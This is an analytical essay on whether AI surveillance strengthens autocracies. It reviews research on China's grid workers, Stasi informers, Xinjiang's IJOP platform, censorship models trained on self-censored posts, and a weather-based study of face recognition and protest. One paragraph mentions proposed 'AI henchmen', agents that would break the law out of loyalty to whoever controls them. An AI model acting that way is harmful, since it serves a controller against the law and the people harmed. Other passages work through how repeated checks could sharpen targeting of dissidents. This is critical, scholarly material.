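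Feldstein (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, lists three advantages of AI for autocrats. It eases the loyalty problem, because a ruler who automates most of the watching needs fewer agents and so has less to fear from them. It also costs less than traditional surveillance and is particularly effective against challengers from outside the regime.

Feldstein also reports that coups accounted for 48.6% of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but only 13% between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and lost elections were the most common causes. On these figures, AI should be more useful to a ruler for containing crowds than for preventing coups. But soldiers' loyalty still matters in a revolt, because the outcome can depend on whether they obey an order to shoot.

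China has automated much of its surveillance but still relies on human agents. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists many jobs in the country's surveillance system, including neighbourhood patrols, monitors of public opinion, and officers who oversee former prisoners and people who have protested. Cities also divide their neighbourhoods into small zones and assign "grid workers" to watch the households and mediate conflicts. *Weaving the Net* describes how Shenzhen has recruited data workers since 2013 to supply its "Smart Brain" with fresh information every day, so the software partly depends on people who go door to door.

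AI can also help a ruler watch these workers. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, calls this a two-layer panopticon, with one layer of surveillance for the public and another for the state's employees. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* describes how Zhang's team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to find out which Chinese cities had bought each kind. Grid workers now carry phones that report their position in real time, and they must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced such monitoring had significantly fewer protests. In Zhang's account, either layer can reduce protest on its own, and the two may reinforce each other. Monitoring employees is cheaper than monitoring everybody, and the public objects to it less.

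The decrease is statistically significant but may not be large, and cities that buy these systems may be improving their policing in other ways at the same time. The mechanism is still believable, because a supervisor with location data can easily catch a worker who stays at home. However, a photograph taken at somebody's door does not prove that the worker learned anything there.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that autocrats with AI surveillance still need people to carry out the coercion, and these people can shirk, defect or disobey. By contrast, *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, in the same issue of the Journal of Democracy (2026), argues that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out civil servants who work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies give these officials new legal protection. It argues that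 such officials have long protected democracy.

Both may be right, because monitoring works better against a lazy official than against a mutinous army. A city can dock the pay of a grid worker whose phone never moved during his patrol. If a whole battalion refuses to fire on a crowd, the ruler may know every soldier's name within seconds but still need another battalion to arrest them. Soldiers will also fear a record of their disobedience only if they expect the regime to survive long enough to punish them. Zhang's evidence concerns routine patrols in a stable state, so it is weak evidence about such a crisis.

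Replacing many agents with a few also makes each remaining agent more important. The Stasi had 189,000 informers and could lose one with little harm. Edward Snowden was a single contractor for the US National Security Agency, yet in 2013 he exposed many of its surveillance operations. The administrators of a dictator's surveillance system could do similar damage, or use the system to collect compromising information about the dictator's allies.

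### Penalties and force without officers

Lian's argument depends on human enforcers, and automated penalties would remove some of them. A computer can block a train ticket or freeze a bank account without anyone confronting the victim. In 2022, bank customers in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou who planned to protest about their frozen savings found that their Covid health codes had turned red, which restricted their movements. A few officials with access to a database could impose these restrictions, which would otherwise have required roadblocks.

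Venezuela did something similar in 2004 with much simpler technology. Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed the list to the bureaucracy in a user-friendly program called Maisanta. Xu cites research that found these voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. At such a low cost per person, a government can punish millions of people it could never afford to imprison. But punishing so many people loses the main benefit of targeted repression, because it gives many moderates a personal grievance.

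Automated penalties cannot clear a square full of people who have decided to accept them, so a ruler would need force. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI could allow regimes to automate violence as well as surveillance. Robots that carry out every order would remove the possibility that soldiers refuse to shoot. The ruler would still have to keep rivals from hacking the robots and would depend on the people who build, repair and command them, but that group is much smaller than an army.

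O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that would break the law out of loyalty to whoever controls them. They propose building agents that follow the law instead. Such agents could stop a police chief who orders an illegal attack on protesters, but they would help less against a dictator, who can change the law before giving the order.

### When surveillance frightens people and when it angers them

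Surveillance would save the most money if it made people behave without further action by the state. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship (2025)* models a person who weighs the wish to dissent against the expected punishment. More surveillance makes punishment more likely, so most people censor themselves more, while a few are bold enough to speak out anyway. The model predicts that, other things being equal, people in Russia will censor themselves more than people in China, because Russia's newest system for controlling internet traffic allows deeper surveillance.

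In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong presents a model in which surveillance can encourage dissent. The government does not know how satisfied its citizens are and has to decide whether to repress them. Surveillance gives it information about both dissidents and how well the status quo is working. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But they also know that the government is paying attention, so they can use dissent to alert it to a political or economic problem.

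The second effect can prevail only if citizens have access to public information. If everyone has seen news of a bank collapse, for example, each person can guess that others are angry too, and surveillance gives them an opportunity to coordinate even if none of them values coordination for its own sake. Their coordinated dissent distorts what the government learns, and the expected level of repression falls. The outcome also depends heavily on how harshly citizens expect the government to react. If Nandong is right, a ruler who expands surveillance has another reason to censor the news.

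Communist Poland provides some evidence that surveillance can backfire. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests*, conclude from interviews and archives that comprehensive surveillance by the secret police caused widespread anger and gave citizens a reason to reveal their true loyalties, which made it easier for them to act together against the regime.

Polish secret policemen, however, were more intrusive than software. Xu (2023) finds that digital surveillance in China suppresses political participation, and argues that it can expand quickly with little resistance because people hardly notice it. This advantage may not last if the state uses the information openly. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, argue that the public's reaction depends both on how intrusive the technology is and on whether people know the state intends to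 control them. People can find this out through wrongful arrests, which Anastasopoulos and Lian expect to cause backlash.

Rulers have a reason to keep most repression quiet. Xu suggests they can publicise a few cases as a deterrent and conceal the rest. Too many visible arrests would reveal how many opponents the regime has. People would also learn to hide their opinions better, which would make future organisers harder to find.

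### The economic damage from Stasi spying

The best measurements of how surveillance affects an economy come from East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared people who had lived in counties with many informers to those from counties with few, following them for up to two decades after reunification in 1990.

Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already unusual. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties had the same laws but different amounts of spying, because Berlin made almost all decisions centrally but let the Stasi's district offices choose their own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. To exclude local reasons for recruiting informers, the researchers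 predicted the number in each county from the average in the rest of its district. They assigned people to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they moved later.

The share of active informers in a county's population ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%, with an average of 0.38%. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 1.4 informers per 1,000 inhabitants, had the following effects:

- Trust in strangers fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points.
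- Monthly income fell by €84, or about 5%, among people who worked. This is as much as they would have lost from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.
- The share of time that people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points, and their probability of becoming self-employed fell by 1.6 points.

These effects imply a large loss per informer. An increase of 1.4 informers per 1,000 people is one more informer for about every 700 people. If half of those 700 had jobs, together they lost about €30,000 a month.

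The order of events fits the explanation that spying destroyed trust and the loss of trust then harmed the economy. Political interest and engagement were lower immediately after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. Education seems to have been an important link, since people from heavily monitored counties got less of it. Lichter and colleagues attribute this to mistrust, but the Stasi also kept suspected critics out of universities, so part of the damage may come from punishment rather than surveillance.

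The results depend heavily on the method. Across all counties, trust in strangers was slightly higher where there were more informers, and the relationship became negative only when the study compared neighbours across borders. ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a summary from the research institute where Siegloch worked, says that the effects decrease from one generation to the next and that the Stasi alone cannot explain the gap between East and West. It also reports that people from heavily monitored counties spent five more days per month unemployed, which must be a mistake for five days per year, because 1.4% of a year is five days.

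The timing of these losses matters to a dictator as much as their size. The study measures them only after 1990, when the regime that recruited the informers was gone. A ruler who expects to be in power for ten years may accept economic damage that appears after that, but a party that plans to govern for generations has more reason to avoid it.

AI surveillance may also do less harm of this kind. Stasi informers spied on their friends and colleagues, so East Germans had good reason to distrust the people around them. A program that reads messages does not require anybody to betray a friend, which is one reason Xu expects digital surveillance to do less social harm. But China has kept its human informers, so its citizens still have to wonder whether their neighbours are informing on them.

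## Errors, evasion and distorted data

A government that arrests organisers instead of placating everybody saves money only if it knows who the organisers are. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot tell it reliably enough. They call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and expect it to outlast any improvement in the technology. Their argument has four premises:

1. **Every prediction needs a threshold.** Wherever a regime sets it, the police punish some innocent people or miss some opponents.
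2. **Threats are rare.** Most of the people whom even an accurate program flags are therefore innocent.
3. **People adapt.** Once the police rely on a keyword or a travel pattern, people avoid it. They invent slang or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes a poor guide to this month's.
4. **Officials distort the data.** Local officials hide incidents when their superiors demand stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell the software overstate its accuracy.

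Officers could check every alarm by hand, but alarms would then pile up and the regime would lose the speed it bought the software for. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore predict "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash, loosens it abruptly, and later tightens it again.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Whether better AI can help depends on how much rarity, adaptation and distortion really limit accuracy.

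### Searching a million people for a hundred organisers

The invented city from the earlier example has one million people, including 100 committed organisers. A test that is right 99% of the time, both for organisers and for everyone else, would flag 99 organisers and miss one. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 residents, or 9,999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,098 suspects would be an organiser. At $50,000 per arrest, detaining them all would cost about $505 million, or 25 times the $20 million in services that the arrests were supposed to replace.

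Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". That is true for a test of fixed accuracy, but a regime can test people more than once. If it put the 10,098 suspects through a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, 98 organisers and 100 innocent people would remain. Arresting all 198 would cost $9.9 million, which is less than the services cost. A third such check would leave 97 organisers and one innocent person.

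Each check multiplies the odds that a suspect is an organiser by 99. But extra checks also miss a few more organisers (three after three checks, instead of one) and take more labour. At an hour per name, the second check would occupy about 1,260 officers for one day.

The weak point is independence. If the innocent people who failed the first check are more likely than others to fail the second, most of the benefit disappears, even when the second check still recognises 99% of the organisers:

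| Share of the 9,999 innocent suspects whom the second check also flags | Innocent people left | Share of remaining suspects who are organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% (same mistakes) | 9,999 | 1% |

Checking against another kind of data, such as phone locations, does not always catch a mistake, because different kinds of data can produce the same one. An organiser's sister may write to her every day, visit her home and walk past the same cameras. She would then look suspicious in message, location and camera records even if she had no interest in politics.

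An officer who interviews the sister can learn things that no database contains. But he isn't an independent check if he has already seen the computer's result and will lose his job for releasing the wrong person. A hidden microphone provides better evidence, and a police force that could never bug a million homes may be able to bug a few thousand. Better AI combined with some conventional police work can therefore greatly reduce the problem, though usually by less than the simple multiplication suggests.

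### Recognising a person and predicting a threat

How easily the police can check an alarm also depends on what the software is meant to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but consider it far less reliable for picking out future troublemakers among millions of ordinary citizens.

When a blacklisted petitioner buys a train ticket, the computer only has to match an identity number to a list. Face recognition makes more mistakes, but an officer can correct most of them within a minute by asking for an identity card, a second check that is unaffected by whatever caused the mistake.

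Police cannot check in advance whether somebody will organise a protest next spring. If they arrest him now, they will never find out whether the prediction was right, because he cannot organise a protest from prison. They may still record the arrest as a success. A model trained on such records predicts whom the police tend to suspect, which may be quite different from who is dangerous.

Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, by the writer Cory Doctorow, describes an American example of this. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the predictive-policing program PredPol on Oakland's 2010 drug arrest records and compared its predictions with survey evidence on drug use. The program would have sent officers mainly to a largely Black, working-class neighbourhood, although people used drugs all over the city. When the researchers simulated the resulting arrests and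 fed them back in, the program recommended the same neighbourhood even more strongly.

Much political policing falls between these two tasks. A person who is already organising a protest has usually written to somebody about it, so there is evidence to find. Language models probably help most here, since they can search messages for a plan. They have less evidence to search if the future organiser has not yet thought of a plan.

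### Xinjiang and the regime that accepts false alarms

The calibration dilemma also assumes that punishing innocent people hurts the regime. In Xinjiang, the authorities acted as if it hardly did. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that combines the region's surveillance data, flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app officers use to access the platform for its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered the app.

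The app treats much lawful behaviour as suspicious, such as using more electricity than normal, donating to a mosque, and "not socializing with neighbors". It lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Chen reports in *Human Rights Watch decodes surveillance app used to classify people* that the authorities were most interested in 36 "person types". Human Rights Watch could not log in to the live system, so the app shows what officers were told to look for but not how many people they found.

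In one week of June 2017, the Integrated Joint Operation Platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures of Xinjiang, according to a leaked bulletin from the Communist Party command that ran the crackdown there (Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, 2017). Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and criminally detained 706. They placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. That leaves 419, so officials cleared at most 2% of the people flagged.

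The same bulletin reports problems with the data. Some of the people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some suspects were dead but other people were still using their documents. The Command described people who were hard to check as "risks within risks" and demanded more effort to find them, rather than concluding that the platform was unreliable.

A second bulletin shows how weak the human check was. According to the Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app called Kuai Ya and flagged 40,557, or about 2%. Local officials had three days to investigate them one by one. If they could not rule out suspicion, they were to put the person in "concentrated training". Officials often cannot prove in three days that somebody is harmless, so a check with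 this rule confirms most of the platform's mistakes.

Evasion did not offer much protection either. The platform flags phones that go "off-grid", and the Kuai Ya bulletin counts 1,597 people who had "shut down" more than three times. A state that treats hiding as evidence can use people's attempts to avoid surveillance against them. It will also catch people whose phones shut down because of old batteries, but it has little reason to correct this unless it wants to avoid mistakes.

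Even an accurate search can flag ordinary material if the state defines a threat broadly enough. Human Rights Watch found in *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) that police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in nine months for any of 50,000 files that they considered "violent and terrorist". The police found matches on 1,400 phones, about one in 860, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs* (2023). Software seldom errs when it compares files with a list, so most of these matches were probably correct by the police's own standard. But the matching files included common religious material as well as violent videos.

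According to official documents, people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and Human Rights Watch concludes that countering real terrorism was not a central goal of the system. If the aim is to frighten or re-educate a whole group, detaining a harmless member is not a failure. Xinjiang's Muslims also had little power to punish the government for its mistakes. The dilemma therefore applies best where a regime needs the people it searches to keep cooperating. Elsewhere false alarms still cost money, as Xinjiang's security budget suggests, but a rich state can afford them.

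### Training a censor on censored speech

Frightened people also say less. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that the more a state represses its citizens, the less useful information their posts contain, and the worse an AI trained on those posts performs. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", and originally called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

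Pluralistic gives the fullest description of his experiment, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Yang collected 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the Covid pandemic. The platforms did not yet have to censor certain posts about it, so he treated them as a record of what people really thought.
2. He obtained a censorship model that a real Chinese social media company used, and ran it on the posts to see which ones the company would now block.
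3. He simulated different levels of repression, in which users withheld sensitive posts or pretended to hold safer opinions, and measured how well an AI performed after learning from the resulting data.
4. He also simulated a crisis, in which users stop censoring themselves.

The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and the loss was greater in the crisis. This makes sense, because in a crisis people suddenly write things that were missing from the training data. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that adding even large amounts of self-censored text brought only negligible improvement. Such text contains very little open criticism, however much of it is collected.

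Adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers made the AI significantly more accurate, although it remained much worse than one trained on the full set of uncensored posts. An open internet in other countries can therefore make a government's domestic censorship more effective.

The posts and the company's censorship model were real, but the self-censorship was simulated, and actual users may censor themselves differently. The company's model also supplied the answers treated as correct, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that one model.

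The Twitter result may matter more now than when Yang's paper first circulated in 2023. Developers train language models on text from around the world, so a censor who uses one starts with much of the foreign data that Yang had to add. The newsletter AiNews describes leaked instructions for such a model to flag posts that use idioms or historical analogies as subtle political criticism, most of which a keyword filter would miss.

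In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang argues that neither more data nor more computing power is enough, partly because censorship affects the text that models are trained on. The Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained language software on each and found that it associated democracy, freedom and events in Chinese history with very different adjectives. This is a serious problem for a student who asks a chatbot about Mao, but probably a smaller one for a censor, since a model trained on flattering accounts of the Party can still recognise an insult to it.

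Coded language is harder to censor. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that foreign posts are only partly useful for training censorship models, because people on Chinese platforms write in homophones, puns and allusions that people abroad do not need. He therefore advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that they do not give censors examples of the code. He adds that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases.

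An episode from September 2025 suggests that a new allusion escapes censorship only briefly, though that can be long enough for a protest. At a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese posts about "150 years old" surged before the censors suppressed them. Soon afterwards, a user of the messaging app WeChat found that his private joke about "immortality" never reached his colleague. Blocking such an ordinary word presumably also stopped messages that had nothing to do with Xi.

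Self-censorship affects what a ruler knows as well as what he can suppress. Farrell points out that authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls and petition systems to learn about citizens' discontent without revealing it to other citizens. AI summaries of self-censored posts would overstate how content people are. A commenter on his essay objected that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, relying on local officials and informers. The objection is reasonable. Bad data makes surprises more likely, but a regime can survive them if its police and army stay loyal.

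### How belief in surveillance deters people

Surveillance can deter people even when nobody is watching them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could see any inmate at any moment, so every inmate had to behave as though the guard were watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats get a similar benefit by exaggerating what AI can do, which they call the "panopticon bluff". Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* that AI's real power for such leaders often comes from people believing that it sees everything.

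What matters to a citizen is how much safer it is to stay quiet. With *s* again as the detection rate and *f* as the false-positive rate, and assuming that the police punish everyone the system flags:

*deterrent effect = (believed s − believed f) × severity of punishment*

A regime can raise the believed *s* with a few television reports about advanced cameras. The formula also shows that false alarms weaken deterrence less than one might expect. In the city with 100 organisers, 99% of the people the first test flags are innocent, yet staying quiet still reduces a person's risk from 99% to 1%. Deterrence fails when people believe that dissenters usually escape, or that obedient people are in almost as much danger as dissenters.

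Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a system losing its credibility is from 2022, when bank customers with frozen accounts received red health codes in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The software worked correctly, but officials had reportedly entered false results on purpose. Customers still protested over the frozen accounts that July, and the protest ended in violence. From then on, anyone with a red code had reason to wonder whether it had anything to do with Covid-19.

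Anastasopoulos and Lian cite psychological research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. This may not apply well to coercion, because people need not trust a health code to fear it. A red code stops them from boarding a train whether or not they are ill. The Henan case probably damaged the government's legitimacy more than its ability to frighten people. It may even have made some people more afraid, because it showed how easily an official could confine them.

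In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in several Chinese cities. Many demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for censors to detect. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance. On 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions, while the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

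This case, which Anastasopoulos and Lian present as threshold whiplash, fits their theory only loosely. The health codes were designed to detect infections, and the government relaxed its rules on the virus, not on dissent. Economic strain had also made the restrictions expensive. The protests are better evidence that a system built to identify individuals is of limited use when a large crowd shares the same grievance. Iran's street cameras did not prevent the uprising of January 2026 either.

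Anastasopoulos and Lian advise democrats to publicise the failures of these systems so that people are less afraid of them. This advice could be dangerous where the surveillance is no longer a bluff. A dissident who assumed ten years ago that nobody had time to read her messages was probably right, but language models have since made reading them very cheap.

The belief can still collapse quickly. Frightened people pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, so each of them underestimates how many others are discontented. If a few speak out and are not punished, others learn that the risk is lower than they thought and that they are not alone.

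## Does surveillance AI reduce protest? Evidence from China

The arguments about calibration and self-censorship are theoretical. Most of the evidence on whether surveillance AI reduces protest in practice comes from China, where local governments buy the technology on a large scale and the finance ministry keeps a database of their contracts.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing cities that have bought surveillance AI with cities that have not doesn't show whether it reduces protest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Suppose face recognition cuts protests in an industrial city from 40 a year to 30, while a quiet town without it has 5. The city still has six times as many protests as the town, so comparing the two would hide the reduction.

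Comparing a city with its own past can mislead in the opposite direction, by making surveillance AI look more effective than it is. Police often buy the software after a wave of unrest, and most waves subside by themselves. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.30 between a Chinese prefecture's unrest in one quarter and in the next. This means that, on average, about 70% of an unusual surge is gone three months later, so a police chief who bought software at the peak could easily credit it with the decline.

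### Using the weather as an experiment

To avoid both errors, the four economists combined records of contracts, unrest and weather. They started with 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at every level signed between 2013 and 2019, and kept the 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from one of 7,837 firms that make face-recognition AI. For unrest, they used 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world.

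Police buy more AI in response to unrest, as their contracts confirm. An additional 18.5 events of unrest in a prefecture in one quarter (one standard deviation) led to roughly 0.7 additional AI contracts in the next (about 0.2 standard deviations). This is a large increase in unrest, since the quarterly averages are 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts. Procurement was only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

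Beraja and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the unrest that local weather could explain. Their main estimate of the effect on procurement almost doubled, to 0.38. But this method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24.

They also used weather for the harder question of whether the AI works. Bad weather can keep people at home, but it can also cause hardship that brings them onto the streets. The researchers did not decide in advance which kind of weather favours protest. Their test had three steps:

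1. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather variables and their combinations for those that best predicted unrest. It also took into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because weather matters little when nobody has a reason to protest. The best predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere.
2. The researchers added up all the AI that each prefecture's security agencies had bought by the previous quarter.
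3. They tested whether protest-friendly weather raised unrest by less in prefectures that had more AI.

In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

*unrest = (β₁ × AI) + (β₂ × weather) + (β₃ × AI × weather) + permanent local differences + nationwide changes*

All three variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages. In the baseline estimate, *β₂* is 0.92 and *β₃* is −0.23. One standard deviation more protest-friendly weather therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI.

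The researchers repeated the test with other things that might explain the difference. The percentages below follow from their baseline coefficients.

| One standard deviation more of | Reduction in the effect of protest-friendly weather |
|---|---|
| Security agencies' face-recognition AI | 25% |
| Security agencies' AI combined with cameras | 62% (the researchers say "in half") |
| Cameras alone | None detectable |
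| AI bought by public banks, hospitals, schools and similar bodies | 5%, which could be chance |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1%, which could be chance |

The tests with hospitals' AI and with past unrest are placebo tests. If well-governed prefectures bought more modern technology and also had less unrest, AI in hospitals and schools should also have appeared to reduce unrest. If an earlier wave of protest had exhausted people or provoked a crackdown, past unrest should have mattered. Neither made a clear difference. Local leaders' chances of promotion also made no noticeable difference, and adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result.

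### How much the weather test can prove

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to about a half. The baseline result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers adjust for how prefectures of different population change over time, the estimate rises to about 28% and becomes significant at the 5% level. The placebo test with hospitals' AI is also weaker than it looks. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the gap between 25% and 5% is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance alone could have produced it.

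The figure for AI combined with cameras comes from a model that includes the product of the AI stock and the camera stock but neither stock separately, so it cannot cleanly separate the effect of combining them from the effect of having a lot of AI.

A more basic problem is that AI, unlike the weather, was not distributed among prefectures by chance. Anything else that security agencies bought at the same time could have reduced unrest. The Population Studies and Training Center reports that cities that monitored their grid workers also had fewer protests, so some of the effect that Beraja and colleagues attribute to face recognition may be due to better-supervised patrols.

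The weather test also doesn't show how many protests AI prevents in total, because that depends partly on *β₁*. This is close to zero for AI alone but about 0.25 for AI combined with cameras, which means that the better-equipped prefectures had more unrest in average weather. That is probably because police buy equipment where they expect trouble, the same problem that makes simple comparisons unreliable. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that AI dampens surges of unrest, but it can't be used to estimate how many protests are avoided per million yuan spent.

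### Fewer patrols and more software

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that software replaces some patrols but creates work for people who can interpret its output. That would lower the cost of repression even if the number of protests stayed the same. However, this comparison doesn't use differences in the weather, so the results could also reflect police forces automating and cutting hiring to save money.

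"AI-tocracy" refers to a feedback loop in which unrest leads to government contracts, the contracts improve the technology, and better technology strengthens the regime. To test whether contracts improve the technology, the researchers looked at firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers.

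Besides bringing in money, security contracts can give a firm access to enormous amounts of government data. One contract with a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province required a face-recognition system that covered at least 30 million people. A firm can use what it learns from such data in products for shops and offices. This may explain why security contracts had a larger effect than contracts with other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest.

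Winning a security contract also made firms about three times as likely to start exporting, although only 1% of the firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts suffered. But they studied only face-recognition companies, so they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI. They also measured each part of the loop separately, and did not trace any particular product from a protest in one city to fewer protests in another.

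### Counting cameras from the street

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, mapped surveillance cameras in China by running image-recognition software on 8.2 million street-view photographs from 577,637 places. Procurement contracts could not provide this map because they show that a government bought cameras but not where they were installed. The paper then compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests and with data on which cities had bought face recognition.

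Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The study's abstract describes the association as strong but does not give its size. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places they suppressed protest, but only within about 200 metres. Some of those protests appeared to move to between 200 and 400 metres away, and the cameras had no effect beyond 400 metres.

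Protests could have moved away from cameras more often than the weak evidence suggests, because the resulting increase elsewhere would be small and hard to detect. The ring between 200 and 400 metres from a camera has three times the area of the circle inside it. Even if every deterred protest moved into that ring, the number per square kilometre there would rise by only a third as much as it fell within 200 metres of the camera.

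*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* explains the pattern with two mechanisms. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move out of view. Face recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows, wherever they plan to hold it. The software needs images from the cameras, which would explain why the two work better together.

Police can sometimes intervene early in a protest without knowing who is involved. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes software that detects the protest itself. Its alerts could bring officers to the scene while there are still only a few people to disperse.

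Like *AI-tocracy*, the paper finds that cameras achieve little across a whole city without software, and that software works best with many cameras. This agreement is valuable because the paper measures cameras differently and covers far more protests. But both papers use procurement records to measure face recognition, so both could be wrong about it for the same reason. The citywide result is also an association, and cities that buy face recognition may differ from others in ways that affect protest.

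An essay for the Social Science Research Council reports that human agents and digital surveillance both reduced the number of protests. Adding agents also made a citizen's complaint less likely to escalate into unrest, but adding cameras did not. A camera may stop unpaid workers from gathering outside an office, but it cannot settle their dispute with the employer. Agents know the people on their beat and have a strong incentive to settle disputes. Under one scoring system, an agent loses one point for failing to keep patrol records, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

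### When people get used to surveillance

The effect of surveillance may also change with time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studied whether Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely under surveillance. It used extensive fieldwork and a natural experiment, in which two pilot surveillance projects happened to coincide with two national surveys.

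New surveillance increased compliance significantly, but the increase faded, and strengthening the surveillance later did not preserve it. Chen and Zhan argue that people get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk of breaking the rules. In the earlier deterrence formula, people start with a high estimate of the detection rate and lower it when they see others break the rules without being caught.

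A government could respond with more intrusive measures, but Chen and Zhan concluded from separate survey experiments with more than 2,000 people that overly intrusive measures may provoke resistance.

Everyday compliance differs from staying away from a protest, where the punishment can be much worse, but the result is still a reason to be careful with *AI-tocracy*. Its contracts date from years when the technology was new and spreading quickly, so some of the measured effect may have come from novelty. How much of the effect would last depends on how the technology reduces protest. Fear can wear off, but if face recognition works mainly by helping police find organisers, it may remain effective after people relax, since organisers who stop worrying about cameras may be easier to catch.

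### Protests that never reach the data

Researchers can count only the protests that somebody reports. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation that tracks protests through its China Dissent Monitor, checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, from the second half of 2025. Censors or users had removed two-thirds of them. Deletion was most common for posts about petitioners, injured people and their families, protests in Beijing or Xinjiang, and officials detaining people or using violence.

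Uneven censorship could produce the main result of *AI-tocracy* even if AI had no effect on protest. Suppose protest-friendly weather causes 40 additional events in each of two prefectures, and censors hide a quarter of those in the prefecture with more AI. The records would show 30 additional events there and 40 in the other prefecture, which is the same pattern that successful surveillance would create.

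Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and the counts they checked from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, were very similar to their own. Their results were also broadly alike for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Deletion on Douyin in 2025 is also imperfect evidence about the censorship of news reports from before 2021.

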